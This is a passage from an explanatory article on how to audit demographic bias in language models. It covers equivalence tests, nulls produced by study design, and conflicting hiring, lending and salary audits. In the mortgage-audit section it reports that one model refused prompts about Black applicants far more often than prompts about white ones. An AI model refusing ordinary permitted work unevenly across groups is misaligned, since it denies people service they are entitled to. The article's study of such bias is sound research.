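The result also depends on which tests are corrected together. When Young and Matthews applied the Holm correction separately to each set of seven identities, six differences were significant. All six favoured Black patients over the white man and came from prompts that stated race. They fell in five of the 102 sets that used the 50 cases. With no real effects, a 5 percent error rate could produce a false finding in about five sets, so the number of significant results is weak evidence of a real effect. But false findings would be unlikely to all favour Black patients. Black patients also received higher average pain ratings than white patients in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated race. A small real effect is plausible, although the median difference was only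 0.03 points on a ten-point scale.

Corrected p-values near 0.05 can also be unstable. One moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses, although its data had not changed, because the test used a random sample of sign patterns. The researchers then increased the sample from 10,000 patterns to 200,000.

The audit also shows why one name per group is too few. In Study 1, the model gemma3 gave every other identity a slightly higher average pain rating than the white man, which looks like a consistent bias. But the study used two names for the white man, and the other identities scored 0.133 points above Greg Baker and only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker would have attributed the difference to race and sex, when it may be a reaction to one name. The seven comparisons also share the same reference answers, so a low rating for Greg Baker raises all seven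 differences at once, and they can't be counted as independent evidence of bias.

### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. In Young and Matthews's Study 1, no difference in opioid recommendations was significant, but the intervals reached as far as −25 and +20 percentage points when the case was the unit of analysis. The study therefore could not rule out a gap twice as large as the 11-point gap in an emergency-department study they cite, in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid.

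An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no effect and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out effects at or beyond the positive margin, at the 5 percent level.
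3. Do the same for the negative margin.
4. Declare the effect equivalent to zero within the margin only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent chance of error at one end.

A significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than a chosen margin, so a result can pass both tests, either one or neither. Gao and colleagues set no margin, so the table uses half a point as an example.

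| Result | Margin | Significant? | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, racial gap of 2.12 points in yes answers | 0.5 points | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, pain rating 0.15 points higher for Black men than for white men | 1 point | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini, racial gap of 0.14 points in yes answers | 0.5 points | No | Yes |
| Study 1, strong-opioid recommendations | 10 points | No | No |

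The conclusion is only useful if the margin is well chosen. Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings, half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. They acknowledge that this is generous for a comparison between groups, so they also tried smaller margins. On the 50 cases, all 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a tight margin of 0.253 points.

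The bounds for opioids are looser. On the same cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were equivalent within 5 points. Covering all 238 required a margin of 16.3 points. These results rule out very large disparities in this task, but not smaller ones that would still matter to patients.

A published minimum detectable effect can also be too small if it is calculated from the wrong unit. Young and Matthews report that Study 1 could detect opioid differences of 4 to 14 points. That calculation treats the 30 or 60 pairs per identity as independent, although they came from only six cases. They acknowledge this limitation, and in Study 2 they used cases as the unit.

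### Nulls that the design produced

Some audits were unlikely to detect a bias even if the model had one. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case description. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83 and 61 percent of answers. The pilot showed almost no racial difference because the models were mostly copying the rating instead of assessing the pain. Young and Matthews left the rating out of the main study.

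A similar problem arises when a model answers yes in nearly every case. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the 50 clinician-written cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so a preference for another group could have raised the offer rate by at most 5 percentage points. Readers should therefore check the overall rate of yes answers before trusting a null result.

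Answer options can also mask a model's preference. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares four audits of "decision models". One audit found no demographic effect in a model named Jev across 150 scenarios, but its author traced the null result to a bonus for the first option listed and to a "don't know" option that absorbed many answers. In another audit, removing the option to abstain led to confident stereotyped choices. Which version of the test is relevant depends on whether the product lets the model abstain.

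Older bias benchmarks now have this problem with many leading models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten tests on ten models. On BiasAsker, one of the tests, the median model answered "equal" 98 percent of the time, so the test could barely distinguish between models, although Gemini 3 Flash answered "equal" only 45 percent of the time. The paper reports that eight other tests all detected occupational gender bias, with intervals that exclude zero, but those intervals are weak evidence of bias. They are for the average absolute size of the models' scores, which is positive even if every score is random noise.

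Audits of the newest models are still rare. Young and Matthews collected answers in early November 2026 from models including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October. No comparable audit of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 seems to have appeared by early December.

### Opposite results from the same model

Other audits have found biases in different directions, partly because they asked models to do different things.

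In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications, combining a stated race (Black or white) with three credit scores. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. When names signalled race instead, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 0.10 points. Disparities were larger for riskier loans. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60 percent.

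The researchers had planned for unmatched groups, which would need 962 applications per group to detect a 3.7-point gap in approvals. Comparing versions of the same application was much more precise. The standard error of 0.5 points implies they could detect a gap of about 1.4 points.

Claude 3 Opus, one of seven other models tested, answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. Among the prompts it answered, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants. That figure leaves out the difference in refusals, which is also unequal treatment.

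In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate each person's salary. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions. Racial differences varied more between models.

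But the male and female versions differed in more than names, titles and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive", and the women's used words such as "empathetic". The gap persisted in 48 alternative analyses of the salary data, but reanalysis cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, because they always changed together. Keita and colleagues ran a smaller factorial experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models, crossing the gender of the name, title and pronouns with the gender of the wording. Male-coded wording raised the estimates in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns clearly raised them in only four. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns made no significant difference in either role, so its original gap may have come from the wording alone.

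GPT-3.5 was in all four audits of hiring or lending, which makes it possible to compare their results for roughly the same model.

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject invented applicants | Favoured white-associated names | Favoured men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian versions | Favoured women |
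| Bowen and colleagues | Recommend mortgage approvals and rates | Favoured white applicants | Not tested with GPT-3.5 |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate salaries | Varied between groups | Higher estimates for men |

The salary result does not necessarily contradict the teaching result. A salary estimate combines a judgment of the applicant with a prediction about the market, so a model might rate a woman more highly than a man and still predict lower pay for her because women earn less in the labour market. None of these studies tested that explanation.

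The contrast between the two hiring audits is harder to explain. Gaebler and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 with changes to their own design. They reworded the prompt in four ways, removed the written summary, left out the interview transcripts, moved the job to a mostly white school district and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. The model still rated women and minority applicants moderately higher, so none of those features alone seems to explain the direction of their result.

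The strength of the applicants might explain the difference between the two results. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of the applicants in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so names could change the decision mainly for weaker applicants. Average ratings reflect applicants of every strength. If the model penalised Black-associated names on weak applications and favoured them on strong ones, both results could be right. Bowen and colleagues found larger disparities for riskier loans, which fits a penalty on weak applications, but nobody has tested the full explanation in hiring.

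The amount of context may also matter. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks that found a bias of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates when realistic context was added to hiring prompts. The teaching applications were long and detailed, while the audit by Gao and colleagues used short structured profiles. The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found that models gave lower scores to women when a posting used assertive language, and to non-white candidates when it used coded exclusionary language.

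The model versions also differed, as Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, while Gao and colleagues list theirs as a May 2023 release. In the mortgage audit, however, the 2023 and 2024 versions both favoured white applicants, so the update did not reverse the bias there.

The opposite results in hiring remain unexplained because the two audits differ in their cases, answer format, signals and model version. To find the cause, an auditor would have to keep the model fixed and vary the other features separately. It is probably too late to do this with GPT-3.5, which Keita and colleagues had to leave out of their follow-up because OpenAI had retired it.

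### What an average gap hides

An average gap of zero can result from opposite biases that cancel out. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and an automated screening process scored them. The average gender gap in scores was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and an advantage in some female-dominated ones. An employer who hires only engineers would learn little from the average across all occupations.

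To find such patterns, an auditor can choose a few subgroups in advance, such as types of job or levels of qualification, and test whether the gap differs between them. Searching through many subgroups afterwards will turn up some large gaps by chance.

A small average gap can affect many people. If a model screens a million applicants with Black-associated names, a gap of half a percentage point means 5,000 fewer yes answers than the same applicants would get with white-associated names, and a gap of 2.12 points means 21,200 fewer. A very large audit may find a statistically significant gap that is too small to matter to one employer but may matter to a regulator who looks at the whole market.

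The harm can grow when many employers use the same model. Suppose an applicant applies for ten jobs, and each application has a 50 percent chance of rejection under a white-associated name and 52 percent under a Black-associated one. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is about 0.10 percent under the first name and 0.14 percent under the second. If all ten use one model that always gives this applicant the same answer, the chance of ten rejections rises to 50 percent under the first name and 52 percent under the second. Different models can have a similar effect if they tend to reject the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases across models to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring.

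Equal treatment of names does not guarantee equal outcomes for real applicants. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs before nine general-purpose models scored them. Like the name-blind screening model that Gaebler and colleagues imagined, this setup would have passed an audit that varied only names, but the selection rates still differed by race. For eight of the nine models, the impact ratio (the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group) was below 0.8, the level at which US regulators start to suspect discrimination.

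These ratios need careful reading. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and the paper promotes the company's own model, which has a ratio of 0.957. Comparing the lowest and highest of seven racial groups also exaggerates differences when some groups are small, because chance alone will push some rates up and others down. For GPT-4o, the ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, while Black and white candidates had similar selection rates of 65.9 and 68.5 percent. An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the groups were equally qualified for the jobs.

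An impact ratio can also miss unequal treatment. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92 percent of applicants with white-associated names and 90 percent of those with Black-associated names. The applications were otherwise identical and the gap was much too large to be chance, yet the ratio is 0.98, far above 0.8. The disparity looks larger when measured by rejections, since applicants with Black-associated names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.
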